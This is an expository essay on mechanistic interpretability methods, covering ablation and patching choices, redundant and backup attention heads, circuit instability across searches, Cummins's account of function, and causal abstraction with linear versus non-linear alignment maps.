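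Averaging separately at each token position made more difference. On Greater-Than, the resulting circuit had an overlap of 0.298 with the circuit found with ordinary mean replacement, and it disagreed with the model on 41% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of Gaussian noise in GPT-2 small, from 0.01 to 5. The set of important connections changed with the strength, so small and large disturbances evidently test different things. The circuits' similarity to one another varied most at a strength of around 0.2.

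Other recent results are more encouraging. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of corrupted input for finding repeated segments in protein sequences, and concluded that the choice affects the size of the circuit more than it affects the underlying mechanism. Makou and colleagues varied how common the input tokens were. They found that the connections shared by most of their circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same tests detected two mechanisms in these transformers, so the earlier agreement wasn't just a failure to detect differences.

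A better experimental design can also make the replacement value matter less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small, which contribute little until the Name Movers fail. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave scores from 0.60 with zero ablation to 0.75 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance. A ranking that took the ablation of other heads into account scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the replacement values were zeros, means, resampled values or noise. The one-at-a-time results varied because that design was poorly suited to heads that act only when others are missing.

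### Fitting the contrast to the claim

A researcher can find a suitable contrast by adding "rather than" to the claim. If a head helps GPT-2 small write "Mary" rather than "John", the corrupted input should make "John" the right answer and change as little else as possible. If the head helps the model write a name rather than another kind of word, the corrupted input should be a similar sentence in which the next word should not be a name. If the claim is about how the model handles repetition in general, the corrupted input can use three different names, so that none is repeated.

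Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and wide ones for confirming. A narrow contrast shows what a component responds to. To confirm a whole circuit, they advise using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupting all the components outside it, and checking that the behavior persists. Showing that a component plays no role also requires a wide contrast. Under a narrow one, the component may have no effect only because it did the same thing on both prompts.

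Checking the corrupted run before patching shows whether the corruption worked as intended. After a successful swap, GPT-2 small should score "John" above "Mary" by about the same margin as it scored "Mary" above "John" before. If "Mary" still scores higher, the corruption was too weak. If the two names score about the same, the corruption has probably done more than change the answer, as happened when noise divided the Name Movers' attention.

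Components with well-established roles make good controls. If a method marks head 0.10 as harmful on IOI, its other results are suspect. If it misses two of the three Name Movers, the contrast between the original and corrupted inputs may be isolating something other than the name.

It also helps to repeat the experiment with variations that shouldn't matter to the claim, such as other names or a larger averaging set. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how the circuit changes as the corruption varies. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* explains that the MIB benchmark instead pairs each prompt with a fixed corrupted input. This makes methods comparable, but they all miss whatever those inputs fail to reveal.

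Different contrasts can correctly give different lists of components. The corrupted inputs for N, D and W gave three lists, each correct for its own question. A researcher should worry when the list changes and the claim doesn't account for the change.

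## Deciding which components are in when several would do

Even after a researcher has chosen a capacity, a metric, a contrast and a replacement value, the network may have more parts that can do a job than the job requires. People similarly have more kidneys than they need, and Cummins used kidneys in 1975 to argue against Ernest Nagel. Nagel had proposed that when biologists say chlorophyll has the function of enabling photosynthesis in plants, they mean that plants can't photosynthesize without chlorophyll. On this view, a part has a function only if the system needs the part.

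Artificial pumps are an obvious problem for Nagel, since an animal fitted with one doesn't need its heart. A defender can restrict the claim to normal circumstances, in which no surgeon has interfered. Cummins replies that this doesn't help with kidneys. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but in normal circumstances his right kidney would keep his blood clean on its own.

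Cummins argues against the view that only the pair of kidneys has the function. On that view, if scientists had at first known only about the left kidney, anything they said about its function would have been false merely because the body contained another organ they hadn't found yet. He adds that the two halves of the brain duplicate some of each other's mechanisms. Scientists can often say what one of these mechanisms does without being able to say when the brain would need it, which may differ between people or change over one person's life.

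On Cummins's definition, a part has a function if an adequate account of the containing system's capacity cites something the part can do, even if the system doesn't need the part. An account of how blood stays clean cites both kidneys, because both filter it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation tests whether a network needs a component, so it has the same problem with redundant heads that Nagel's proposal has with kidneys. Ablating heads can also change how the others behave. For example, the Backup Name Movers take over when an experimenter ablates the Name Movers. McGrath and colleagues (2023), whose work Makou and colleagues summarize, called this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

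Suppose a group of heads directly adds $d$ to the logit difference, and that ablating them makes the rest of the network add $r$ more than before. The ablation then measures

$$\text{effect} = d - r$$

If the Name Movers add 3 to the logit difference, and the backups add 2 when the Name Movers are removed, removing the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by only 1. If the backups compensated fully, it would not fall at all, and the heads that contribute most to it in the intact network would appear to contribute nothing.

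The backups are like a spare tire, which does nothing until another tire fails. Other redundant parts work at the same time, as kidneys do. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Dutta and colleagues found that several pathways wrote the answer in parallel while Llama-2 7B reasoned step by step. One pathway might take its information from the question and another from the worked examples or the model's reasoning so far.

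### Noising and denoising

*Noising* means patching from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests whether a component's clean signal is necessary for the answer. *Denoising* means patching from the clean run into the corrupted one, which tests whether that signal is enough to restore the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose heads P and Q each send a signal on the clean input and none on the corrupted one, and a later component combines the signals. If that component works as an OR gate, it gives the right answer when it receives at least one signal, and if it works as an AND gate, it needs both.

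| Gate | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| OR | The answer stays right, so each head looks idle | The answer becomes right, so the test finds each head |
| AND | The answer becomes wrong, so the test finds each head | The answer stays wrong, so each head looks idle |

A person's two kidneys form something like an OR gate, because either one is enough. Redundant heads work the same way, so a researcher who only noises one component at a time will miss them. Someone who only denoises will miss heads that depend on each other.

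Using both tests doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the right answer requires a signal from a third head, R, and another from P or Q. Noising one head at a time finds only R, because P and Q can stand in for each other. Denoising one head at a time finds nothing, because no head can restore the answer alone.

To find them, the researcher has to patch heads in groups. Denoising P and R together restores the answer, and so does denoising Q and R together, but denoising any one of the three alone does not. This suggests that a better test is whether a part belongs to some group that is enough for the behavior but would not be enough without that part. P and Q both pass, which is the result Cummins wants for the two kidneys. But GPT-2 small's 144 heads give the researcher 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three to test, and there are far more groups of connections.

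Algorithms such as ACDC avoid this search by removing connections one at a time. When two connections form an OR gate, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. If a network consisted entirely of such pairs, two runs that tested the connections in random orders would make the same choice for about half the pairs. The resulting circuits would share only about one third of the connections that appear in either, even though both circuits perform every step.

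### Where to draw the line

The gates' signals are either present or absent. In real networks, effects are continuous, and researchers use a threshold to separate the components they call part of the circuit from those they call idle.

Makou and colleagues chose a threshold for ACDC by trying 11 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ on each of five Pythia models. They wanted small circuits whose predictions stayed close to the full model's. Smaller circuits usually match the model less closely, so several thresholds were defensible, and the researchers had to pick one for each model. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three. In Pythia-410m, their circuits had roughly 3,500 of the 80,581 connections, and an adjacent threshold could have given fewer than 1,800 or more than 7,000. The number of connections that count as contributing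 to the behavior therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

A threshold also favors jobs that a network concentrates in a few parts. If one head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, it passes a threshold of 0.1. If 20 heads add 0.05 each, none of them passes, although together they also add 1.0.

An effect just below the threshold isn't different in kind from one just above it, and Cummins's definition doesn't imply that it is. Researchers can reduce the arbitrariness by reporting effect sizes along with the list of components. It also helps to check whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. Makou and colleagues measured how well connections selected for one kind of input helped with other kinds, and the result changed by at most 5.5 percentage points between neighboring thresholds.

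### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

Researchers usually average an effect over prompts before comparing it with the threshold. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effects vary between prompts in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. When they patched every connection on each prompt separately, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

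A connection's average effect can be reliable even when the effect varies between prompts. Suppose the effect has a mean of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.005. If the threshold is 0.050, the connection will practically always be in the circuit. If the threshold is 0.098, it will drop out in about a third of samples. The circuit is therefore unstable mainly because of connections near the threshold, and there can be many of these.

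To see how the variation affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset's prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and searched for a circuit on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of the same size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The circuits could still have a stable core. For example, a method that always selects the same 44 connections and picks another 56 at random from 112 candidates would give an overlap of about 0.56.

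The overlap was 0.790 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more stable than the particular connections selected.

Many of their circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. Those from the resampled datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the method produced IOI circuits with 3 to 12 connections, which disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Differences between circuits that don't reproduce the behavior are weak evidence that the network has several ways of producing it.

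Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability, which would mean that even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Non-identifiability should produce instability, but so can small samples or errors in the gradient estimates. In earlier work on toy networks, Méloux and other colleagues checked every candidate and found that several circuits, and several algorithms, could pass the same tests. For larger networks, they suggest reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets and treating 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

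### Two IOI circuits with few shared connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits on purpose. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns which connections to keep while setting all the others to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with an added penalty for reusing its connections:

$$\text{loss} = F + aS + bC + cO$$

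The search looks for a circuit with a low loss. $F$ is high if the circuit performs the task badly, $S$ if it has many connections, and $C$ if the rest of the network can still perform the task without it. $O$ is the penalty for overlap, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights on the last three terms.

On IOI, the search found a circuit A with 1,158 connections and a circuit B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starts overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other datasets, pairs of circuits found with the penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

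Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, so random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The real pair shares twice that many, which is still very few. The two circuits have far more of their components in common, 64.2%, but each uses around 70% of all the components in the network, so random selections would overlap by about 54%.

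Removing A leaves the network with 46.2% accuracy, about as good as guessing between the names, even though the 1,193 connections of B that aren't in A are still there. So B doesn't take over from A the way one kidney does when the other is removed. It seems to need some of the 96 connections it shares with A, or to work only when the rest of the network is set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that alternative circuits like B are already active in normal operation, but they tested B with everything else set to zero, so their test doesn't show what B does in the intact network.

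### A circuit with three connections

Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every IOI circuit. Starting from these, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that is 86.7% accurate when everything else is set to zero. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output.

Head 10.7 is the copy-suppressing head that usually lowers the logit of the right name on IOI prompts, so it is surprising to find it producing that name. The connection into the head probably carries only the information that the head writes, not the information that determines where it attends. Without information about where to attend, the head should attend equally to all $n$ tokens of the prompt. If full attention to a name would lower that name's logit by $w$, then "John", which occurs twice, loses $2w/n$ and "Mary" loses $w/n$, so the net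 effect favors "Mary" by $w/n$. In the intact network, the head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit more than the logit of "John".

Chen and colleagues also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact network. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which means the network usually preferred the wrong name. They conclude that no single connection is indispensable. The large drop is puzzling because the three connections form a chain, so cutting one link already blocks the whole chain. The further damage must come through other routes that these connections feed, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

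The three connections do seem to matter as a group. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all of them, DiscoGP could no longer find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It could still find accurate circuits without them when the researchers separated the prompts by the order of the names. Chen and colleagues take this to show that the group is indispensable only if IOI counts as one task. But separating the prompts also makes the task easier. If the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying that name without detecting which name occurs twice, so the circuit might explain a different capacity.

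### How much a circuit has to reproduce

Chen and colleagues repeated their IOI searches with ACDC and with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which connections to keep. For ACDC, they varied only the order in which it tested heads within a layer. The results suggest that the variety of circuits found depends on how strict the search's requirements for a circuit are.

| Search | Average connections in a circuit | In every circuit | In at least one circuit |
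|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| DiscoGP with random starts only | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to get the name right | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match all predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| ACDC, replacing values with zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| ACDC, replacing values with corrupted ones | 353 | 174 | 608 |

The number of runs affects the last two columns, so the fairest comparisons are between rows for the same method. When Edge Pruning had to match the network's whole output distribution, 226 connections appeared in every circuit, or 45% of the average circuit. When it only had to get the name right, the share fell to 11%. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater agreement to connections that preserve the model's output in general and have little to do with the task. They may be right, but many different circuits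 can put "Mary" ahead of "John", and fewer of them can also reproduce everything else GPT-2 small predicts.

The last column also shows how the liberality objection returns. If a connection has a function whenever it belongs to *some* successful circuit, then at least 7,382 connections have one, and that count was still rising after 20 searches with DiscoGP. If it has to belong to *every* successful circuit, only 11 do. The larger number is probably inflated by connections that the circuits could do without.

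Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that redundancy of this kind is to be expected. A network with $E$ removable parts has $\binom{E}{s}$ possible circuits of size $s$. If the parts' effects on the output simply add up, two of these circuits must have nearly the same total effect whenever

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here $B$ is the largest effect any part has on any output, $\delta$ is the difference that counts as negligible, and $D$ is the number of outputs to be matched across all the prompts. The right-hand side is the number of distinguishable total effects, so if there are more circuits than that, at least two must have total effects that can't be told apart.

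The argument is weaker than it looks. The proof counts the outputs of heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so there are about $5.8\times10^{45}$ possible circuits containing half of them. Even if no component has an effect larger than $\delta$, the right-hand side of the inequality is $157^D$, so the inequality holds only for $D$ up to 20, such as one logit difference on each of 20 prompts. Counting individual connections would raise this limit. More importantly, two circuits can have the same effect as each other and both fail to match the full network. The proof assumes that they resemble it, so the evidence that several faithful circuits exist has to come from the experiments.

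### Seventy-five circuits and a shared core

Makou and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a similar observation. In their task, a model reads five tokens, followed by a target token and ten distractors. It then reads the same five tokens again and has to produce the target. They grouped tokens into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC 75 times, using three samples for each combination of the five conditions and five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

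Removing a circuit left its model with 0% accuracy in 69 cases and less than 0.5% in the others, yet the circuits differed considerably. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions as a share of the full circuits' accuracy.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy kept by the connections common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
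| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Running ACDC on another sample from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band. If the researchers had extracted only one circuit for rare tokens and one for common tokens, they could easily have concluded that Pythia uses different mechanisms to copy them.

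Their functional tests suggest otherwise. Circuits were about as accurate on another sample from their own band as on the sample they came from, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Connections found in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Makou and colleagues call the misleading differences between the bands' circuits "phantom specialization". They think ACDC picks from a set of interchangeable circuits, and that small differences between inputs determine which one it picks.

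The shared core, defined as the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring connections to appear in all five conditions reduced the figure to 14% in Pythia-1.4b. This drop would be expected if the circuits have to include one of several alternative connections at some steps, because even a slight preference for one alternative would be enough to put it in most circuits but not all of them.

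The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare tokens. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. They got a similar overall result on subject-verb agreement, though the asymmetry was mostly reversed. They didn't test whether the model handles rare and common tokens differently at particular token positions.

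Jingcheng Niu is an author of both this paper and Chen and colleagues', but the two differ in emphasis. Makou and colleagues describe one mechanism with interchangeable parts, while Chen and colleagues describe many competing mechanisms and no indispensable core. The experiments used different methods and don't directly conflict. Makou and colleagues replaced values with ones from corrupted inputs and required circuits to stay close to the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues replaced values with zeros, scored circuits on which name they rated more likely, and penalized shared connections. Chen and colleagues' procedure is better for discovering what a network's parts could do, but Makou and colleagues' gives better evidence of what they ordinarily do, because it disturbs the network less and sets a stricter standard for the circuit.

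### Many parts with the same function

For Cummins, redundancy usually means that several parts have the same function. If two heads both promote "Mary" in the intact network, an adequate account of how the network ranks "Mary" above the alternatives has to cite both. Citing only one is like explaining waste removal by mentioning only the left kidney, which explains how a person with one kidney removes waste but not how a person with two does.

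A head's absence from a circuit is therefore poor evidence that it has no function, since ACDC may have removed the head only because it tested that head before its partner. A head's presence is better evidence that it has a function, and discovering a second circuit doesn't cancel that evidence, just as discovering the right kidney would not have refuted what scientists had said about the left. The second discovery does refute the claim that the first circuit is *the* mechanism, or that nothing else contributes.

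There is sometimes no fact about how much each part contributes. When two heads form an OR gate, noising either one alone has an effect of 0, and denoising either one alone has an effect of 1. Splitting the credit equally would be a convention. Both heads still have the function, because whether a part contributes doesn't depend on how we divide the credit.

The three-connection circuit raises a different problem, because it explains how GPT-2 small can prefer "Mary" after an experimenter has silenced nearly all of it. In Cummins's terms, the silencing changes the containing system $s$, so head 10.7 may have a function in the silenced network that it lacks in the original. If the equal-attention explanation is right, the head helps the silenced network prefer "Mary" through a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use.

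Claims about heads may also hold even where claims about connections fail. In the standard copying mechanism, one kind of head records which token came before, and induction heads use that record to continue the sequence. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism belonged to the part of Makou and colleagues' circuits that was common to all conditions. That part included all of the heads they labeled as induction heads in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m. A researcher could therefore be fairly confident that these heads help Pythia copy sequences, while being unsure which connections they use.

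## From a measured effect to a role in an explanation

Suppose a researcher has made all of these choices carefully and found a head with a large, repeatable effect. Ablating it cuts GPT-2 small's average lead for "Mary" over "John" from 3.5 to 1.5, whichever replacement value she uses. She still hasn't found the head's function by Cummins's definition, because her experiment shows that the head matters but not what it does or how that helps the network choose the right name.

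Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They draw a warning from experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in the bird's brain disrupts its singing immediately, but destroying the region impairs singing only temporarily. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Ablating an attention head is ambiguous in the same way, because the result depends partly on how later heads react.

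### What the part does

The drop of 2 fits at least three accounts of the head.

- *Writing:* The head writes "Mary" to the output, which adds 2 to the lead.
- *Directing:* The head makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary", and they write the name.
- *Scaling:* The head cancels a part of the residual vector to which the logits don't respond, and so keeps the vector short. Without the head, the divisor in the final rescaling step is 2.3 times as large, which shrinks every logit difference to 43% of its size.

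These accounts agree about the ablation but disagree about other measurements.

| Account | Head's direct effect on the lead, with the divisor held fixed | Name Movers' attention after ablation | Logit difference between two unrelated words after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2 | Roughly unchanged | Roughly unchanged |
| Directing | 0 | Moves away from "Mary" | Roughly unchanged |
| Scaling | 0 | Roughly unchanged | Shrinks to 43% |

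Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which a researcher states the operation she thinks the component performs, then works out where and when its effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Any of the three accounts could be true of a head with this effect size, but the head is a Name Mover only if the first is true.

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a description of a component can cover what activates it or what happens afterwards, but should preferably cover both. Researchers often look for the cause by collecting the inputs that activate a component most strongly and checking what those inputs have in common. The review cites a study of BERT, an older Google language model, in which people gave the same directions in activation space very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples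 came from. Other researchers have found plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

Describing only a component's effects can also mislead. The common shortcut of converting its output straight into logits captures only its direct effect, so a head that works by redirecting the Name Movers could seem to do almost nothing. The copy-suppression account of head 10.7 covers both what the head attends to and how it then changes the logits.

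Even a description that covers both is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. One demanding test is to replace the parts it describes. The review gives the example of Cammarata and colleagues, who thought they understood how an image-recognition network detects curves and replaced parts of the detector with simple handcrafted ones. If the network still works afterwards, the description has probably captured what the original parts contributed.

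### How the parts work together

An analytical account must explain how the parts depend on each other, so a list of what each part does is still not enough. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other.

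When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. So either side can maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets one side restore the other. Recording from the two sides separately would have shown that both predict the movement, but not that one can restore the other.

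The same problem arises in a network. Suppose one head redirects attention and another copies names. Both descriptions could be true even if the first head redirects the attention of some third head and does not affect the copying. To show that the two heads work together, a researcher has to change only what the first sends to the second and check that both the second head's attention and the final answer change as the account predicts.

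### What the requirement rules out

The liberality objection relied on the fact that every head affects a vast number of logit differences. Most of these effects don't satisfy the requirement for an account, because usually all we can say about them is that the head adds a number to a sum, which is as trivial as the account of circulatory noise. In an untrained network, probably none of the effects satisfy it.

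The requirement therefore rules out most of the excess functions that motivate the liberality objection. But like Cummins's three measures, it doesn't rule out the claim that head 10.7 helps GPT-2 small get names wrong.

Requiring an adequate account would exclude nothing if every part of every network had an account that passed every test. To rule this out, researchers need a precise standard for when a network fits an account.

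### Causal abstraction

The best-developed standard is causal abstraction, which one can think of as a formal version of Cummins's analytical account. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version that researchers typically use, which has four parts.

1. A *high-level algorithm* computes the output by way of named intermediate variables.
2. A *map* says which part of the network's internal state corresponds to each variable.
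3. An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but gives one variable the value that it has on the source. She then runs the network on the base and makes the matching replacement in its internal state.
4. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

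Suppose a small network adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its hidden layer holds two numbers, $u = a+b$ and $w = c$, and its output is $u + w$. One account is that the network computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. Another is that it computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$. Both give the right total for every input, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which account is correct.

Interchange interventions can do this. In this example, the base input is 1, 2, 3, with a total of 6, and the source input is 4, 5, 7. The last column gives the accuracy over all possible pairs of inputs.

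| Claim | Algorithm's output after the swap | Network's output after the swap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ holds $a+b$ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 100% |
| $u$ holds $b+c$ | 1 + 12 = 13 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 6.7% |
| $w$ holds $b+c$ | 1 + 12 = 13 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 10% |

The false claims score above zero only because some swaps happen to give the same total. The third claim, for example, succeeds whenever the base and the source have the same $b$.

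An ordinary patching experiment on $u$ would show that $u$ matters, because the output rose from 6 to 12. Causal abstraction tests whether the output became exactly what the account predicts. In Cummins's terms, the containing capacity is adding three digits, the algorithm is the analysis of that capacity, and the map specifies which parts have the simpler capacities. The function of $u$ is to hold the sum of the first two digits.

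Real networks rarely keep a variable in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between the two runs and convert the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, researchers train the map so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. The original method allows only linear maps. This restriction relies on the assumption that the network stores each variable along certain directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption.

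### How an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

A different adding network shows what goes wrong without the assumption. One of its layers holds the total $a+b+c$ and a serial number that identifies the input. For the digits 1, 2, 3, the layer holds 6 and 123. The next layer reads only the total. The network has already finished adding, so it would be wrong to say that the layer passes on $a+b$ and that a later step adds $c$. A flexible enough map can still make that account score 100%.

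1. The map gives every input two new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. For 1, 2, 3, both could be 123. The value of $a+b$ can then be read from the first coordinate, because the input determines it.
2. The researcher replaces the first coordinate with the one from the source, which gives the pair 457 and 123. No ordinary input produces this pair.
3. The map has to convert the pair back into a total and a serial number. Since the pair never occurs naturally, whoever designs the map is free to choose. She chooses a total of 12, because the account says 9 + 3, and a serial number that no input uses.
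4. The next layer reads the total, and the network outputs 12, as the account predicts.

The map did the addition. If the designer prefers the rival account, on which the layer holds $b+c$, she can choose 13 instead and get another perfect score. The 1,000 possible inputs give 999,000 mismatched pairs, and the map can have a separate entry for each.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a trick of this kind works in general, on five assumptions.

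- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of tokens are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same internal state.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as interventions use only values some input could produce. The second assumption fails for the first adding network because the digits 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 leave it in the same state, so no map could recover $b+c$ from that state. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, though they think it usually holds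 in practice.

Their abstract summarizes the theorem as showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Because of the last assumption, "any algorithm" should be read as any algorithm that gives the right answers. The theorem implies that, with unrestricted maps, a perfect score can't show *how* a network adds, but it doesn't let anyone claim that the network is really multiplying.

This is a formal counterpart of the liberality objection, in which a critic picks any effect of a part and then finds a capacity that the effect contributes to. Here the capacity is fixed, but a researcher can pick any algorithm and then find a map that fits it.

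### Experiments with flexible maps

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility and tested them on inputs not used in training. The simplest maps assigned whole neurons to variables, the next were linear, and the most flexible were small neural networks.

In the clearest test, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would learn. Each network received three pairs of vectors. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ mean that the first, second and third pairs match. The task was to compute $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". This is equivalent to $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$, but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to represent the first formula's intermediate steps in its second layer, and another to represent the second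 formula's intermediate steps in the same layer.

| Algorithm built into the network | Alignment map | Score for $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$ | Score for $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$ | Linear | Near perfect | About 75% |
| $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$ | Non-linear | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$ | Linear | About 65% | Near perfect |
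| $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$ | Non-linear | Near perfect | Near perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and the non-linear maps could barely tell the two apart.

Untrained networks make the problem more obvious. On a similar task with only two pairs of vectors, where guessing would score 50%, flexible maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights. For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm. Its one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Flexible maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though the two smaller models never learn to do IOI. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

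An untrained model has learned nothing about givers and recipients, so the map must be solving IOI in these experiments. Each map was trained on a million interventions, which apparently gave it enough examples to learn the task itself.

All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm for the two-pair task, scoring about 50%. That algorithm keeps a copy of the first vector as its intermediate variable. The researchers suspected that their non-linear map was too small. When they trained it on only 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, it scored over 99% on those examples, which supports this explanation. A larger map might therefore have scored higher.

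### Competing explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a reason to doubt that the trouble comes only from extravagant maps. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, so their results don't depend on which candidates a search finds.

They examined two strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The second is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Using the first on a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. A single circuit could also have several interpretations. Using the second, they tested just two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings between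 an algorithm and the network.

Some of this is probably due to the task. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 ways to pair a base with a source. The three-digit adding task has a million such pairs, so a false account has many more chances to fail. However, a larger network also has far more candidate circuits and mappings to test. Enumerating the explanations of a tiny network therefore can't show how many would pass the usual tests in a language model, but it does show that more than one explanation can pass them perfectly.

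### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Cummins's definition supports this restriction because it requires the part to be capable of the activity *in the system*. If the map does the adding, the layer doesn't have the capacity the account ascribes to it, and the account explains a combination of the network and the map.

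The design of transformers is another reason to favor linear maps. Attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying what they read from the residual stream by a matrix, so they can immediately use a variable stored along a direction. A variable stored in a more complicated way would need further processing first. This doesn't show that linear maps are always right, since an MLP block can do some of that processing itself.

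Whether language models store variables linearly is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but it mentions small recurrent networks that use non-linear representations when they repeat sequences of symbols. Sutter and colleagues see stronger evidence that some concepts in neural networks are non-linear. If they are right, a researcher who allows only linear maps will sometimes miss a variable that the network uses.

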